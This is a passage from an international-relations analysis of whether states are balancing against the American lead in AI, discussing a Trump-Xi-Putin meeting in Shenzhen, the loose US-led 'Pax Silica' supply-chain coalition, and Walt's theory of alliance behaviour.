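Secondary states could also worry that the United States and China will settle matters without consulting them. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. That has been American policy for decades, but a government that relies on American help against China has to consider whether better relations between the two countries will make that help less certain.

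Russia also took part in the Shenzhen meetings, where Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five main nuclear powers had issued the same statement in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the new declaration is weak evidence that Russia has changed sides.

### Whether a counter-coalition exists

No coalition has formed against the American AI lead. Russia and China cooperate against American power, but their partnership predates the current competition over AI and has no mutual defence treaty. China's organisation is open to countries that also buy American technology. Canada and the EU are trying to depend less on the United States, but they still buy its chips and rely on its armed forces.

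The United States leads Pax Silica, a loose coalition against Chinese control of the supply chains that AI needs. The coalition aims to reduce dependence on China, but it does not require its members to stop trading with China, and some of them joined mainly for other reasons. It is therefore a weak counter-coalition, which the leading AI power formed against the state in second place.

This outcome fits Walt's expectation that states will not oppose the strongest power just because it is the strongest. It also fits the view that opposing a far stronger state looks futile, which is one explanation for why so few states allied against the United States after the Cold War. Events in these two years do not clearly distinguish the two explanations, because the American advantage in computing power stayed large throughout and most of the states that grew more suspicious of Washington still needed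 something only Washington could provide.
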